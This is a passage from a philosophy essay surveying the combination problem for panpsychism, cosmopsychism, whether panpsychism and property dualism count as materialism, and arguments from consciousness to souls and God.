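In *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009), Goff turned James's doubt into an argument. He now defends a kind of panpsychism, but at the time he thought the view did not help explain human experience. He asks us to imagine his "itchy twin", a physical duplicate of him in which every particle feels itchy. If you stuck a knife into this twin, he would scream and run away, but he would feel no pain, because the only experiences in him are the particles' itches.

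A panpsychist may complain that itches are the wrong raw material, so Goff looks for the best material he can think of. Suppose he feels cold and tired and smells roast beef, all at once. In his "fragmented twin", one particle feels cold, another feels tired and a third has the smell. Every ingredient of his experience is present, but it still seems conceivable that nobody in there feels cold and tired while smelling roast beef. The argument against constitutive panpsychism then runs:

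1. A being with all of a person's particles, and all of those particles' experiences, but no human experience, is conceivable.
2. If such a being is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the particles and their experiences do not necessitate human experience.
4. So human experience does not consist of the particles' experiences, and constitutive panpsychism is false.

This is the zombie argument against materialism, except that the particles have experiences. It is awkward for the many panpsychists who rejected materialism because of the zombie argument, since they have already accepted the step from conceivable to possible. They also cannot reply, as type-A materialists do, that feeling pain is just being in a state that plays a certain functional role, because ordinary zombies would then be inconceivable too.

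Goff supports the first step, which is the disputed one, with a principle he calls No Summing of Subjects. On this principle, we can never deduce the existence of one subject from the existence of others, whatever they feel. We can make such deductions about objects in space. If three blocks are in certain places, it follows that they make up an object with a location of its own. Goff allows one exception to his conclusion, since the twin could not lack the person's experience if a single particle had all of it. But one particle has little influence on what a person does, and its experience would somehow have to track what the whole body was doing.

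The principle is plausible, but it generalises from the experiences we can imagine, and nobody can imagine being a quark. Goff replies that it holds for any feelings, however strange, because it concerns the subjects who have them. This seems right about subjects, but the case is weaker for qualities, as Chalmers shows with a new version of the story of Mary. Suppose that Mary, still in her black-and-white room, also learns what it is like to be a quark and a photon. Chalmers thinks we know too little about such experiences to say whether she could then work out what it is like to see red.

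Coleman makes a stronger claim than Goff, that the combination of subjects is contradictory. In his view, my point of view consists partly in my having only my experiences, and yours consists partly in your having only yours. A mind that combined us would have to have only my experiences and also only yours. But this "only" may not carry over to the whole. A brick may weigh only two kilograms, though the wall that contains it weighs a tonne. Coleman's argument depends on points of view being unlike weights in this respect. Shani and Williams (2025), in *The incoherence challenge for subject combination*, find two competing interpretations of the combination problem, so philosophers who debate whether someone has solved it may have different problems in mind.

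### Bonding

Perhaps a special relation, which Goff called phenomenal bonding, combines many subjects into one. It cannot be a familiar physical relation such as being close together or exchanging signals, because the particles in the fragmented twin already stand in all of those relations. Chalmers still thinks such a bond is possible. If physicists describe only the structure of spatial relations, then distance may have an inner nature, as mass and charge may, and that nature could be the bond.

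Barry Dainton's candidate is co-consciousness, a relation we know from our own experience. When you hear rain and feel cold at the same time, you experience the two together. We would usually say the experiences go together because one person has them both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem* allows that there could instead be one person because the experiences go together.

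Chalmers raises a difficulty about how far such a bond would reach. Suppose the bond is transitive, so that if A is bonded to B, and B to C, then A is bonded to C. Spatial and causal relations connect everything, so if one of them is the bond, the whole universe is a single subject. If the bond is not transitive, there are far too many subjects, each with only a few tiny experiences, and none of them is a person. A human mind requires a bond that joins only the right particles in one brain, and no basic physical relation seems to do that. The integration that Φ measures has roughly the right boundaries, but it is not basic.

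Philosophers also disagree about whether the idea of bonding has enough content to explain anything. Miller's *Forming a Positive Concept of the Phenomenal Bonding Relation for Constitutive Panpsychism* (2017) argues that we can form a concept of the relation that goes beyond its role in combining subjects. S Siddharth's *Against Phenomenal Bonding* (2021) argues that the solution fails. Miller's *A Reply to S Siddharth’s ‘Against Phenomenal Bonding’* (2022) interprets this as a charge of begging the question and argues that Siddharth's argument is unsound. The charge would be fair against anyone who could say only that bonding is whatever makes subjects combine, since the dispute is about whether anything does. Dainton's proposal avoids this charge but faces the problem about reach.

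### Fusion and sharing

On the fusion view of Seager and Mørch, the particles' experiences merge into the person's, so no separate subjects remain to make up the person. Chalmers objects that merging takes time, so the earlier subjects cause the later one. He argues that the person is therefore a new basic thing, and that a law is needed to explain its appearance unless physics already contains such mergers.

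In quantum mechanics, two particles can become entangled, so that the pair has a definite state although neither particle has one of its own. *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) presents this holism as a key to solving the combination problem, and *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025) makes a similar case. Chalmers also takes the idea seriously, but he has several worries. Brains do not seem to contain the stable, large-scale entanglement it requires. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the entangled system is the entire universe, and on others, frequent collapses tend to destroy entanglement. He thinks the most serious problem is that the quantum state of a large part of a brain is not structured like anything we experience. Quantum holism therefore offers some hope of explaining how there can be a single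 subject, but little hope of explaining the structure of that subject's experience, such as why it sees a smooth red wall.

Roelofs has developed a third answer, on which minds can share experiences. Wholes inherit the experiences of their parts, so the same feeling can belong to both a part of your brain and you. Nothing new has to appear when small minds form a large one. In James's example, the row of men would have all twelve thoughts, but this leaves open whether it would also have the thought that the whole sentence expresses. Chalmers objects that reason alone does not establish the rule of inheritance, since we can conceive of parts that feel something in a whole that feels nothing. If the rule holds in every possible world, nobody can explain why.

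### Starting with the universe

Some panpsychists, called cosmopsychists, avoid building large minds out of small ones by starting with one universal consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes their view as a top-down partitioning, in which individual minds are segments of that consciousness. The view builds on Schaffer's argument that the universe is the one basic thing and that tables and particles depend on it. This fits a physics in which fields extend through all of space and particles are local disturbances in them. Cosmopsychists add that the universe has experience. They need not claim that it has thoughts or aims, and its experience might be disordered.

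Cosmopsychists face James's problem in reverse. It seems conceivable that the universe could be conscious while nothing within it is, yet there are billions of human subjects to account for. Chalmers thinks this decombination problem is as hard as James's. Itay Shani, a cosmopsychist, concedes to Coleman that the existence of one subject can't depend wholly on facts about another. He settles for a partial explanation, in which creatures get their capacity for experience, and the fact that they have a perspective at all, from the universe.

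Goff (2024), in *How Exactly Does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, offers a hybrid in which laws of nature create new subjects but no new qualities. It works like this:

1. The universe has an experience that matches everything in its fields, including, in the region of your head, every electron and quark.
2. Under certain physical conditions, a basic law makes a part of the universe a subject in its own right.
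3. A further law transfers to this subject some of the universe's experience in that region, with most of the detail left out. Goff compares this to passing on the sight of a lake without the trees and birds around it.
4. When the creature dies, the qualities return to the universe.

Goff illustrates the transfer with an imagined witch who gets headaches and gives them to passers-by. The passer-by must receive the same pain rather than a copy, so Goff has to treat each particular pain as something that can change owners. For the condition in the second step, he borrows integrated information theory's rule about the highest Φ. He has to exempt the universe from this rule, because otherwise the universe and a person inside it could not both be conscious.

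The hybrid has three advantages. A field can have different qualities depending on its pattern and on the other fields it interacts with, so the palette of qualities is larger. The universe's experience also includes the relations between particles, whereas a collection of separate tiny experiences would have hardly any structure. And the physics does not change when a subject appears, because the same qualities have the same effects whoever has them.

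That last advantage has a drawback. On Goff's account, systems with subjects behave exactly like systems without them. Your pain moves your hand, but it would have moved your hand in the same way if the universe had felt the pain and you had never existed as a subject. Your body would even have said "I am in pain". Goff's account therefore raises the same puzzle about subjects that epiphenomenalism raises about experience, since in each case the thing in question makes no difference to what we do or say.

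### Laws or unexplained necessity

All of these answers add something to the tiny experiences. Goff argues in his 2009 paper that whatever panpsychists add, someone who rejects tiny experiences can add too, and have a simpler theory.

| What the panpsychist adds to tiny experiences | What a rival can say without them |
|---|---|
| Basic laws of combination | Basic laws link brain states directly to human experience (property dualism) |
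| A bonding relation | The same relation joins unfeeling particles into something that feels (a kind of panprotopsychism) |
| Fusion | Unfeeling particles give rise to experience when they form a brain (emergence) |
| Hidden aspects of tiny experiences | The hidden aspects do all the work (panprotopsychism) |
| A necessary connection that nobody can see | Brain states necessitate experience, though nobody can see why (type-B materialism) |

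The first and last rows present a dilemma for panpsychists. If combination needs basic laws of its own, those laws must still mention something as complicated as a conscious brain, which was Smart's objection to dualist laws and later Schaffer's. Human experience also becomes another basic thing, and panpsychists must explain what it causes in a world where particles already move one another. If combination is instead necessary, though reasoning cannot show why, then materialists can say the same about the link between brains and experience. Panpsychists cannot easily object, since they rejected materialism because the physical facts did not seem to entail experience.

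Goff's objection applies only to panpsychism as an explanation of human experience. It does not affect the argument that matter must have some inner nature and that experience is the only inner nature we know. Someone persuaded by that argument has a reason to believe in tiny experiences even if they do not help explain ours.

### Is it a smaller step?

Panpsychists reply that their gap is smaller than the materialist's. Goff (2024) says that a materialist has to get from concepts that describe things from the outside, in quantities, to concepts of how things feel, while a panpsychist uses concepts of how things feel on both sides. He adds that it is much less obvious that an argument like the one about Mary works against panpsychism.

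This reply helps most with qualities, since getting some feelings from others does look easier than getting feeling from no feeling. It helps much less with subjects. We know that each of James's men is thinking, in the same sense in which the row would have to think, but this gives us no idea how the row could do so. Panpsychists who agree with Strawson that brute emergence is impossible can't use the reply either, because a small brute step is still brute. It is a fair point for those who merely compare theories by how much they leave unexplained.

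Another reply addresses the claim that materialists could appeal to the same kind of necessity. Goff explains in *Against Constitutive Russellian Monism* how the positions differ. According to a type-B materialist, someone who knew the full inner nature of a brain state still couldn't deduce that it was a pain. According to a Russellian monist, we fail to deduce this only because brain science describes the state from the outside, and someone who knew its inner nature would see that it was a pain. Strawson similarly suggests that we are missing some aspect of consciousness that would make combination intelligible. This separates the panpsychist's necessity from the type-B materialist's, but it relies on what a better-informed reasoner would see, and panprotopsychists can make the same claim without attributing feelings to quarks.

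Panpsychists who accept laws of combination defend their view by appealing to simplicity. Goff argues that a world with one kind of basic property is more unified than the dualist's world, which has two. He compares panpsychism to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which looks extravagant but strikes many physicists and philosophers as the simplest account of the data. Taylor, in *Is Panpsychism Simple?*, argues that simplicity is a reason to reject panpsychism. Which view is simpler depends partly on what one counts. Panpsychists with laws of combination posit fewer kinds of basic property than dualists but vastly more experiences, and there is no obvious reason they would need fewer laws.

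Two papers are more critical. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) says panpsychism replaces the hard problem with an equally intractable one. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) calls the new problem at least as intractable, and asks how anyone could state or test laws linking physical states to experience, and from whose perspective. "At least as intractable" seems too strong for qualities, given Goff's point about concepts. The testing question is harder to answer, because nobody can check whether an electron feels anything, let alone how its feelings combine.

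Panpsychists also argue that they need more time to explain how experiences combine. In the Brains Blog's *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, Roelofs says it would have been unreasonable to demand that Epicurus know how atoms bond before accepting that there were atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Panpsychism* makes the same point about Darwin, who had no modern genetics, and reports that panpsychists generally agree they have no wholly adequate solution yet. The comparison with Darwin is only partly reassuring, because breeders could see that offspring resembled their parents before anyone knew about genes, whereas nobody has ever observed the experiences of particles, either separately or combined.

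## Are these views materialism under another name?

Strawson thinks that electrons have experiences, yet he calls himself a physicalist. Constitutive panpsychists agree with materialists that what goes on in particles necessitates what a person feels. Property dualists accept evolution and laws of nature, and many accept causal closure. A critic could fairly suspect that all of them are materialists using different vocabulary.

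The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) distinguishes what makes something physical from how everything else must relate to the physical for materialism to be true. On the second issue, the weakest answer is that every particular thing must be physical. Property dualists agree with that, since they think a person is a living body with two kinds of property, so this answer makes them materialists. The strongest answer is that every property must be identical to a physical property, which seems too demanding. The United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit has legal power over lower courts, and that power is unlikely to be identical to any physical property, but its existence doesn't threaten materialism. Many materialists therefore take a position in between, that the physical facts necessitate everything else.

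### What "physical" can mean

Gertler quotes the philosopher Daniel Stoljar's two conceptions of the physical. On the theory-based conception, a property is physical if it is "the sort of property that physical theory tells us about", or if such properties necessitate it. On the object-based conception, a property is physical if a complete account of what ordinary physical objects and their parts are in themselves would have to mention it, or if such properties necessitate it. The two conceptions would agree if physicists described everything about objects such as rocks, but if physicists describe only their structure and effects, as proponents of the argument from intrinsic nature claim, the object-based conception includes more properties.

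Stoljar uses the distinction to solve a puzzle. According to the abstract of his 2001 paper, which the blog *explaining supervenience* (2006) reprints, the debate over physicalism rests on four claims that cannot all be true:

1. If physicalism is true, someone who knew all the physical facts could deduce all the others.
2. Nobody could deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts.
3. If physicalism is false, experience has no physical effects.
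4. Experience has physical effects.

Stoljar thinks that on the theory-based conception, claim 2 is plausible but claim 3 is false. Mary cannot deduce what red looks like from physics, but experience might still have effects through properties of matter that physicists do not describe. On the object-based conception, claim 3 is plausible but claim 2 is false. Mary never knew all the facts that are physical in this wider sense, so her surprise on leaving the room shows nothing about them. The claims seem to conflict only because "physical" changes meaning between them.

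Chalmers distinguishes the narrowly physical, meaning the roles that physicists describe, from the broadly physical, which includes whatever plays those roles. This is close to Stoljar's distinction, but Chalmers points out a case where the two differ. Suppose that physical objects have inner properties that do nothing and that no theory mentions. These properties are physical on the object-based conception, because a complete account of the objects would include them. They are not broadly physical, because they play no role in physics. Epiphenomenalists think of pain in much the same way, so if a brain is an ordinary physical object, the object-based conception may make even epiphenomenalism a kind of materialism. That is a good reason to prefer Chalmers's terms for this dispute.

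A different approach defines the physical by what it excludes. Montero and Papineau's *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism* (2005) discusses the proposal that "physical" should simply mean "non-mental". In *On Characterizing the Physical* (2005), Wilson counts something as physical if present or ideal physics treats it at least roughly accurately and it is not fundamentally mental.

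Wilson explains the ban partly by history. Materialists used to say what matter was like, such as that it took up space, was impenetrable and interacted deterministically. Physicists then found that the constituents of matter have few of these features, if any, so materialists left it to physicists to determine what counts as physical, and became physicalists. But anyone who leaves this wholly to physicists must also accept conscious particles as physical if some future theory requires them. Wilson thinks such a discovery should count against physicalism, and she quotes Papineau and Barry Loewer saying the same.

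*The Negative Characterisation Of Physicalism* objects that defining the physical as "non-mental" does not exclude other things that materialists reject, such as a vital force that pushed on living tissue but had nothing mental about it. Tiehen (2016), in *Physicalism Requires Functionalism*, strengthens the definition by requiring that no fundamentally mental property could even realise a physical one. This condition is demanding, because if charge is only a role, and an experience could play it, charge itself would seem not to be physical.

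The table shows whether each view counts as a form of materialism under each definition. "Panpsychism" here means the version Chalmers takes most seriously, in which experiences play the roles that physicists describe and also make up human experience.

| Physical things are | Property dualism | Panpsychism | Panprotopsychism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What physical theory tells us about (Stoljar) | No | Usually no | Usually no |
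| What makes up ordinary objects as they are in themselves (Stoljar) | Depends on whether brains are ordinary objects | Yes | Yes |
| Roles in physics (Chalmers, narrow) | No | No | No |
| Those roles and whatever plays them (Chalmers, broad) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whatever is not basically mental | No | No | Yes |
| What physics treats, if it is not basically mental (Wilson) | No | No | Depends on whether physics treats inner natures |

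The first row includes "usually" because the word "mass" in physics may refer either to a role or to whatever property plays that role. On the second reading, physical theory is about the inner nature of matter, although it does not describe that nature.

### Strawson's "real physicalism"

Strawson calls his position real physicalism and uses "physical" to cover experiences as well as tables and chairs. Together with his argument against emergence, this leads him to panpsychism. In his view, panpsychists take physicalism more seriously than philosophers who try to explain experience away.

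Most materialists would not call these views materialism. Barbara Montero wrote in 1999 that most physicalists would consider panpsychism incompatible with their view, and Jaegwon Kim held that physicalists are committed to there being no basic mental entities. Wilson gives the best reason for this usage, which is that philosophers use the concept of the physical mainly to state the mind–body problem and the rival answers to it. If an electron's feeling counted as physical, "physicalism" would no longer contrast with panpsychism, or with the view that brains have basic mental properties. Wilson had earlier claimed that physical things are by definition not fundamentally mental, but she came to think this was too strong. She now argues that it makes sense to exclude the fundamentally mental from the physical because of how philosophers use the concept.

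Chalmers thinks his disagreement with Strawson is largely verbal. Strawson denies that anyone can conceive of a person's physical duplicate that lacks experience, and Chalmers says we can. But Chalmers means a duplicate in the respects that physicists describe, whereas Strawson means a duplicate in every respect, so both can be right.

Wilson's usage seems more helpful than Strawson's. Chalmers interprets Strawson's "physical" as covering all natural properties, which makes it as hard to define as "natural", and the lawful spirits of Gertler's séance might count as physical. Still, Strawson makes one point that does not depend on the word. Calling a brain physical does not show that the stuff it is made of is unfeeling, and physicists have not shown this either.

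### Panprotopsychism, the hardest case

Panprotopsychists agree with materialists that consciousness is made up of things that are not conscious, and some materialists also share their belief in hidden natures. Goff divides materialists into pure physicalists, who think a completed physics would reveal the whole basic nature of reality, and impure physicalists, who think it would leave something out. David Lewis and David Armstrong, two of the best-known materialists of the twentieth century, were impure physicalists who believed that the dispositions of particles depend on inner natures that physics can never reveal. But they did not think these natures mattered to consciousness in particular. For them, to be in pain is to be in a state that plays a certain causal role, so anything with the right causal organisation is in pain, whatever the inner natures of its particles. Panprotopsychists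 disagree, because they think something with the same organisation but the wrong inner natures would feel nothing.

Type-B materialists who believe in inner natures are closer still, because they can say that a brain state's hidden nature is what pain is. Goff separates them from Russellian monists by distinguishing transparent concepts from opaque ones. The concept of a sphere is transparent, because someone clever who has it can work out what it is for something to be spherical, namely that every point on its surface is equally far from the centre. The concept of water is opaque, because having it does not reveal that water is H2O.

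Russellian monists think that only the scientific concept of a brain state is opaque. Most type-B materialists would have to say that the concept of pain is opaque too. This disagreement is about more than words, because it concerns whether our concept of pain reveals what pain is. But nobody has a transparent concept of a brain state, so we can't check who is right.

Other critics doubt that panprotopsychists can call themselves materialists even if they want to. Morris (2016), in *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables*, and Christopher Devlin Brown argue that the hidden properties panprotopsychists posit threaten to be "experience-specific", meaning that their relation to experience is part of what makes them the properties they are. No materialist should accept such basic properties. The argument starts from something Russellian monists usually allow, that a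 world with the same structure as ours could have nothing underneath it, or could have different hidden properties and no experience. In Morris's version of the image of God creating the world, God could have made all the physical structure without the hidden properties, and the only reason to add them was to produce experience.

Alter and Coleman reply in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties* that the role we use to pick something out need not be part of what it is. The astronomer Le Verrier identified Neptune as the planet disturbing the orbit of Uranus, but Neptune could have existed without disturbing anything. Panprotopsychists can likewise pick out their hidden properties by their contribution to experience without making that contribution part of what the properties are. Derk Pereboom has suggested perfect solidity, an idea he finds in John Locke, as the inner property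 behind impenetrability. Coleman has suggested qualities such as redness, which would exist in matter without being experienced. Alter and Coleman admit that counting these properties as physical requires "a somewhat expansive notion of the physical".

Their reply seems right about what makes a property the property it is, but a milder form of Morris's worry remains. If bare structure is possible, the hidden properties are needed only for experience, and a materialist who values simplicity may dislike them for the same reason Smart disliked non-physical sensations. Of the two suggested properties, solidity looks respectably physical, but it is hard to see how any amount of it could add up to a pain. Unfelt redness looks like a better ingredient for experience, though much less like anything a materialist would recognise.

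Amy Kind goes further and calls it an illusion that Russellian monism gets beyond the divide between dualism and materialism. Alter and Coleman (2018), in *Panpsychism and Russellian Monism*, argue that monists can answer her. She has a point if the divide is about whether anything basic is mental, because panpsychism then falls on the dualist's side and panprotopsychism on the materialist's, leaving no middle position. There is a middle position if the divide is about whether structure alone is enough for experience, because panpsychism and panprotopsychism both deny that it is.

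### If the laws of nature could not have been different

Some philosophers think that the laws of nature hold in every possible world. On their view, negative charge just is the property that makes things repel other negatively charged things. A particle that did not do this would not have charge under different laws, because it would not have charge at all. Applied to brains, this view seems to turn property dualism into materialism:

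1. Laws of nature connect brain states to experiences.
2. Laws of nature hold in every possible world.
3. So brain states necessitate experiences.
4. Materialism is the view that everything concrete is physical or necessitated by the physical.
5. So property dualism is a form of materialism.

A dualist can reply that step 4 defines materialism too loosely, because one thing can necessitate another of a completely different nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from Kit Fine. Any world that contains Socrates also contains the set whose only member is Socrates, though a set is a very different kind of thing from a man. The encyclopedia describes necessitation dualism, on which mental and physical facts are distinct although the physical ones necessitate the mental ones. If this position makes sense, materialism must require more than necessity, for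 instance that experiences exist wholly in virtue of physical facts.

But this reply conflicts with a principle derived from David Hume, that there are no necessary connections between distinct things, although philosophers dispute the principle. More seriously, the reply takes away the dualist's best argument. If brain states necessitate experiences, zombies are impossible, and our ability to conceive of them doesn't show otherwise. Necessitation dualists must also accept a necessity that reasoning cannot reveal, which is what they objected to in type-B materialism.

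A better reply uses Gertler's criterion for dualism, that structure and dynamics neither make up nor necessitate experience. If laws are necessary because a thing's powers belong to its nature, and brains necessarily produce pain, then the power to help produce pain belongs to the nature of the matter in brains. The claim that laws are necessary does not rule out a property that pushes and pulls exactly as charge does and lacks this power. A body whose particles had this property in place of charge would move and talk as we do, and might feel nothing. It would match us in everything that physicists describe, so the structure and dynamics found in physics would still not necessitate experience.

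Gertler makes a similar point with her séance example. Even if it is a law that candles and incantations summon spirits, it is not one of the laws by which physical things act on one another. A property dualist who takes this route ends up holding that matter has a built-in capacity to produce feeling. That view is close to panprotopsychism and far from the materialism of philosophers who think a brain's structure is enough for feeling.

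### Is Russellian monism unstable?

In *Against the Middle Ground*, Brian Cutter argues against Russellian monism, the family of views that includes Chalmers's panpsychism and panprotopsychism. He defines materialism, dualism, and Russellian monism so that they cannot overlap. Materialists hold that human experience depends wholly on narrowly physical facts, dualists hold that it is basic, and Russellian monists hold that it depends on broadly physical facts but not on the narrow ones alone. Cutter argues that anyone who rejects materialism because of the zombie argument must also reject Russellian monism and accept dualism.

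Defenders of the zombie argument already face the objection that nobody knows all the physical facts, so nobody can be sure that they do not entail experience. The usual answer relies on a general principle. Whatever facts physicists discover will be about structure, and no facts about structure entail facts about experience. Cutter compares this with knowing that no geometrical description of a cup could tell you that the cup is yellow, even if you have not measured it. But other general principles seem to Cutter just as plausible. One, which says that the existence of some subjects never entails the existence of another, is behind the combination problem. Two more threaten panprotopsychism as well:

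- Facts about the inner natures and arrangement of a thing's parts never entail that the whole is conscious.
- Facts that do not mention the sensation of yellow never entail facts that do.

According to the principle about parts, we can conceive of a brain as a whole being unconscious, whatever natures we imagine its particles to have. Shape is different, since we can work out the shape of a whole from its parts. The principle about yellow immediately rules out panprotopsychism, because the basic properties in that view do not include sensations. Panpsychists could avoid this result only by saying that particles have sensations of yellow. Cutter finds this incredible, since not even all animals that can see share our colour experiences.

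Cutter also reverses the zombie argument. A ghost, in Cutter's sense, has exactly your experiences but no body and no parts. Descartes described something like this when he supposed that bodies might not exist. If whatever is conceivable is possible, then something without parts could be in pain, so being in pain cannot be the same thing as having parts with certain natures in a certain arrangement.

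Russellian monists can answer that pain depends on such an arrangement in our case without being identical to it. Cutter replies that nobody fully understands what a table is without knowing that things are tables because of other features, such as their shape. If pain also depended on other features, anyone who fully understood it should know that too. Cutter argues that people who rely on the zombie argument have strong reason to say that introspection reveals the full nature of pain. Yet nobody can tell, by attending to a pain, that it depends on something more basic.

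The best reply is that the general principles are not equally well supported. As Chalmers argues in defence of panprotopsychism, we have good reason to accept the gap between structure and experience in particular. We know what a structural description contains, because it uses only concepts of space, time, cause, mathematics and logic. Cutter's principle about parts, however, covers every possible inner nature, including those nobody has thought of. Cutter objects that materialists make the same appeal to ignorance. But materialists appeal to unknown facts of a familiar type, while Russellian monists appeal to facts of an unfamiliar type, which we have less reason to be confident about.

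The reply is weaker against the principle about yellow, because we know what the sensation of yellow is like. Someone who believes in unfelt qualities can say that yellow itself is in matter and that we sense it when it plays the right part in our thinking. This gets around the wording of the principle, but Cutter thinks we should not take yellow quarks seriously.

The thesis *Rethinking the Motivation for Russellian Panpsychism* offers another response. It grants that panpsychism faces its own version of the zombie argument, but rejects all arguments of this type and still defends panpsychism as the best available solution. Cutter's conclusion does not apply to this position, since it concerns only those who left materialism because of such arguments. But a panpsychist who rejects zombie arguments needs other reasons for leaving materialism, and much then depends on the argument from intrinsic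 nature.

Even if Cutter is right, Russellian monism is not a form of materialism. Cutter treats it as a third position and argues that some of its supporters are not entitled to hold it.

### What is left once dualists accept laws and science?

Dualism seems most like materialism under another name when it is most scientific. If physicists followed Chalmers and added experience to their list of basic things, physics textbooks might include psychophysical laws, and a materialist could claim that materialism was right.

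If "physical" means whatever the true, ideal physics includes, these views could count as materialism, but only by definition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that, under this definition, it is no longer clear that the argument about Mary works. We can be fairly sure that someone who knew all of today's science would learn something on first seeing blue, but we can be much less sure about someone who knew all of ideal physics. Hempel's dilemma raises this problem for definitions that rely on future science. Wilson reports that Chalmers allowed in 1996 that an expanded physics might one day account for the mental. He still called his view dualism, because phenomenal or protophenomenal properties would be basic in that physics.

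Gertler argues that dualists and materialists disagree about what kind of science could explain experience. Dualists can be as hopeful as materialists about empirical science in general. They deny only that a science that explains things purely by structure and dynamics will ever account for experience. A botanist can fully understand photosynthesis without photosynthesising, but on the dualist's view nobody could fully understand a tickle without ever having felt anything. Gertler does not claim that her criterion is the only reasonable one, and she allows that some views that deserve to be called physicalist may meet it. Strawson's view seems to be an example.

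Gertler's criterion separates materialists who think that structure is enough from everyone else, but it does not distinguish among the other views. Those views differ on what duplicates of a person would be like. A structural duplicate matches the person in everything that physicists describe, and a full duplicate also has the same inner natures.

| View | Could a structural duplicate lack experience? | Could a full duplicate lack experience? | Does anything basic have experience? |
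|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism (structure is enough) | No | No | No |
| Panprotopsychism | Yes | No | No |
| Constitutive panpsychism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Property dualism | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least some complex things such as people |

No two rows of the table are the same, so the four views make different claims about the world however we define "physical". The table assumes that property dualists think psychophysical laws could have been different. Emergent panpsychists who rely on such laws would give the same answers as property dualists about human experience, but would add that particles have experiences too.

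Several other disputes are about words, though whether it feels like anything to be an electron is a question of fact. If an experience plays the role of mass, we can say that mass is an experience or that an experience realises mass, and both descriptions can fit the same world. Chalmers describes the first option as a reversal of Smart's identity theory. Smart used "pain" for whatever plays the pain role, which he expected to be physical, whereas here "mass" names whatever plays the mass role, which on this view is mental. "Monism" is also used loosely. Alter and Nagasawa note that some versions of Russellian monism have more than one basic kind of thing and are "monistic in name only".

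Montero has proposed dropping the word "physical" from the debate. In a passage quoted in *Montero's Incomplete Post-Physicalism* (Closer To Truth), she recommends framing the mind–body problem as a question about the mental and the nonmental, and hopes this will make the debate clearer and perhaps possible to finish. This would remove the dispute over Strawson's label. But it would also group panprotopsychists with ordinary materialists, because neither thinks that anything basic is mental, even though the two would still disagree about whether a structural duplicate of a person must feel anything.

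## Do these views lead back to souls, cosmic purpose or God?

Property dualists and panpsychists face the suspicion that anyone who puts something non-physical at the foundations of the world may end up admitting souls, cosmic purpose and a creator as well. Atheists raise this as an objection to the views, while several theists recommend accepting the conclusion.

### From property dualism to souls

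Property dualists usually say that the thing in pain is the living body or its brain. In 2010 the philosopher Dean Zimmerman argued that no ordinary physical object suits this role, because ordinary objects are vague. Blood constantly carries oxygen into the brain, for example, and nothing settles the exact moment at which a molecule becomes part of it. The reasoning then goes roughly as follows:

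1. If property dualism is true, phenomenal properties are as basic as mass and charge.
2. Basic laws give basic properties to definite things, so a pain needs a definite owner.
3. Many slightly different collections of particles have an equally good claim to be the brain.
4. If all of them have the pain, one head contains a vast crowd of sufferers. If only one has it, the law picks that one for no reason.
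5. So the owner must have exact boundaries. It is either an unusual physical thing, such as a single particle in the brain, or something non-physical.

Zimmerman thinks none of the unusual physical candidates is more likely than a soul that the brain produces.

Materialists also have many candidates for what counts as the brain, but they can say that "in pain" is a loose description of more basic facts, as "bald" is. Chalmers can't easily say this, because he holds that experience is basic and doubts that it has borderline cases.

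A better reply for the dualist is to separate the question of whether a pain occurs from the question of what has it. A mountain's summit has a definite height, although nobody can say exactly where the mountain ends. Likewise, a law could say that a certain pain occurs whenever matter is in a certain state, without mentioning brains. Which lump of matter has the pain would then depend on how we use the vague word "brain". This seems to answer step 2, but it makes experiences more basic than the people who have them, and many dualists think a pain needs someone to feel it.

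The reply is also open to an argument in Susan Schneider's *Why Property Dualists Must Reject Physicalism About Substance*. On the bundle theory, a thing is just a bundle of its properties. If some properties in the bundle are irreducible experiences, Schneider asks, why should the mind count as a physical thing? A property dualist could concede that the mind is not purely physical and still deny that it is a soul, since a bundle that includes the body's properties can't leave the body.

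Other dualists could look for a physical owner of experiences with exact boundaries. Integrated information theory picks out a definite set of neurons, the one with the highest Φ, though each neuron has fuzzy edges. Cosmopsychists can choose the universe, which has no surroundings to blur into. Panpsychists can start with particles, but they still have to explain how particles make up a person.

Howard Robinson has a different argument from vagueness. He holds that composite physical objects are partly products of how we conceptualise the world, so we can't be such objects ourselves. Zimmerman (2020), in *Robinson’s Regress Argument from Vagueness to Dualism*, finds interesting lessons in this argument but does not think it defeats materialism.

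Even if Zimmerman's own argument works, it supports only a soul that the brain produces by a law of nature, and it gives no reason to think this soul survives the brain's death. Such a soul would be natural by Chalmers's standard. Carrier's test of reduction would exclude it, but that test also excludes basic pains.

### The older arguments for God

Arguments from consciousness to God go back at least to John Locke in 1689. Robert Adams, Richard Swinburne and J. P. Moreland have given well-known modern versions. According to Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, these tend to share a structure:

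1. Physicalist accounts of consciousness fail.
2. So any explanation of why brain states go with particular experiences must appeal to an agent's intentions, not to science.
3. There probably is an explanation.
4. The best candidate for the agent is God.

Adams's puzzle about where the taste of anise lies in relation to blue comes from an argument of this kind. If no scale orders all experiences, it is hard to see how a scientific formula could match them to brain states. Swinburne thinks the links between brains and experiences are so complicated that they are very unlikely to hold without an explanation. In *Consciousness and the Existence of God*, Moreland argues that if irreducible consciousness exists, it is evidence for God. He also argues that naturalists who think their view explains the most should accept only physical things, properties and laws.

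Chalmers would reject the second step, because his psychophysical laws link brain states to experiences without involving anyone's intentions, and he does not think basic laws need further explanation.

Cutter and Crummett also want to show that God exists, but they doubt that complexity helps. If physicists found that a new particle obeyed an enormous list of unrelated laws, any particular list would be improbable without God, but just as improbable with God unless it produced something valuable. Other critics think the first step proves less than theists need. LaRock and Jones, in *Arguing from Consciousness to God’s Existence via Lowe’s Dualism*, point out that physicalism has rivals besides theism, including Russellian monism, and that theism has serious problems of its own.

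### Why does pain go with avoidance?

Cutter and Crummett therefore start from the narrower fact that experiences go with brain states that suit them. They call this psychophysical harmony. At first they assume dualism and causal closure.

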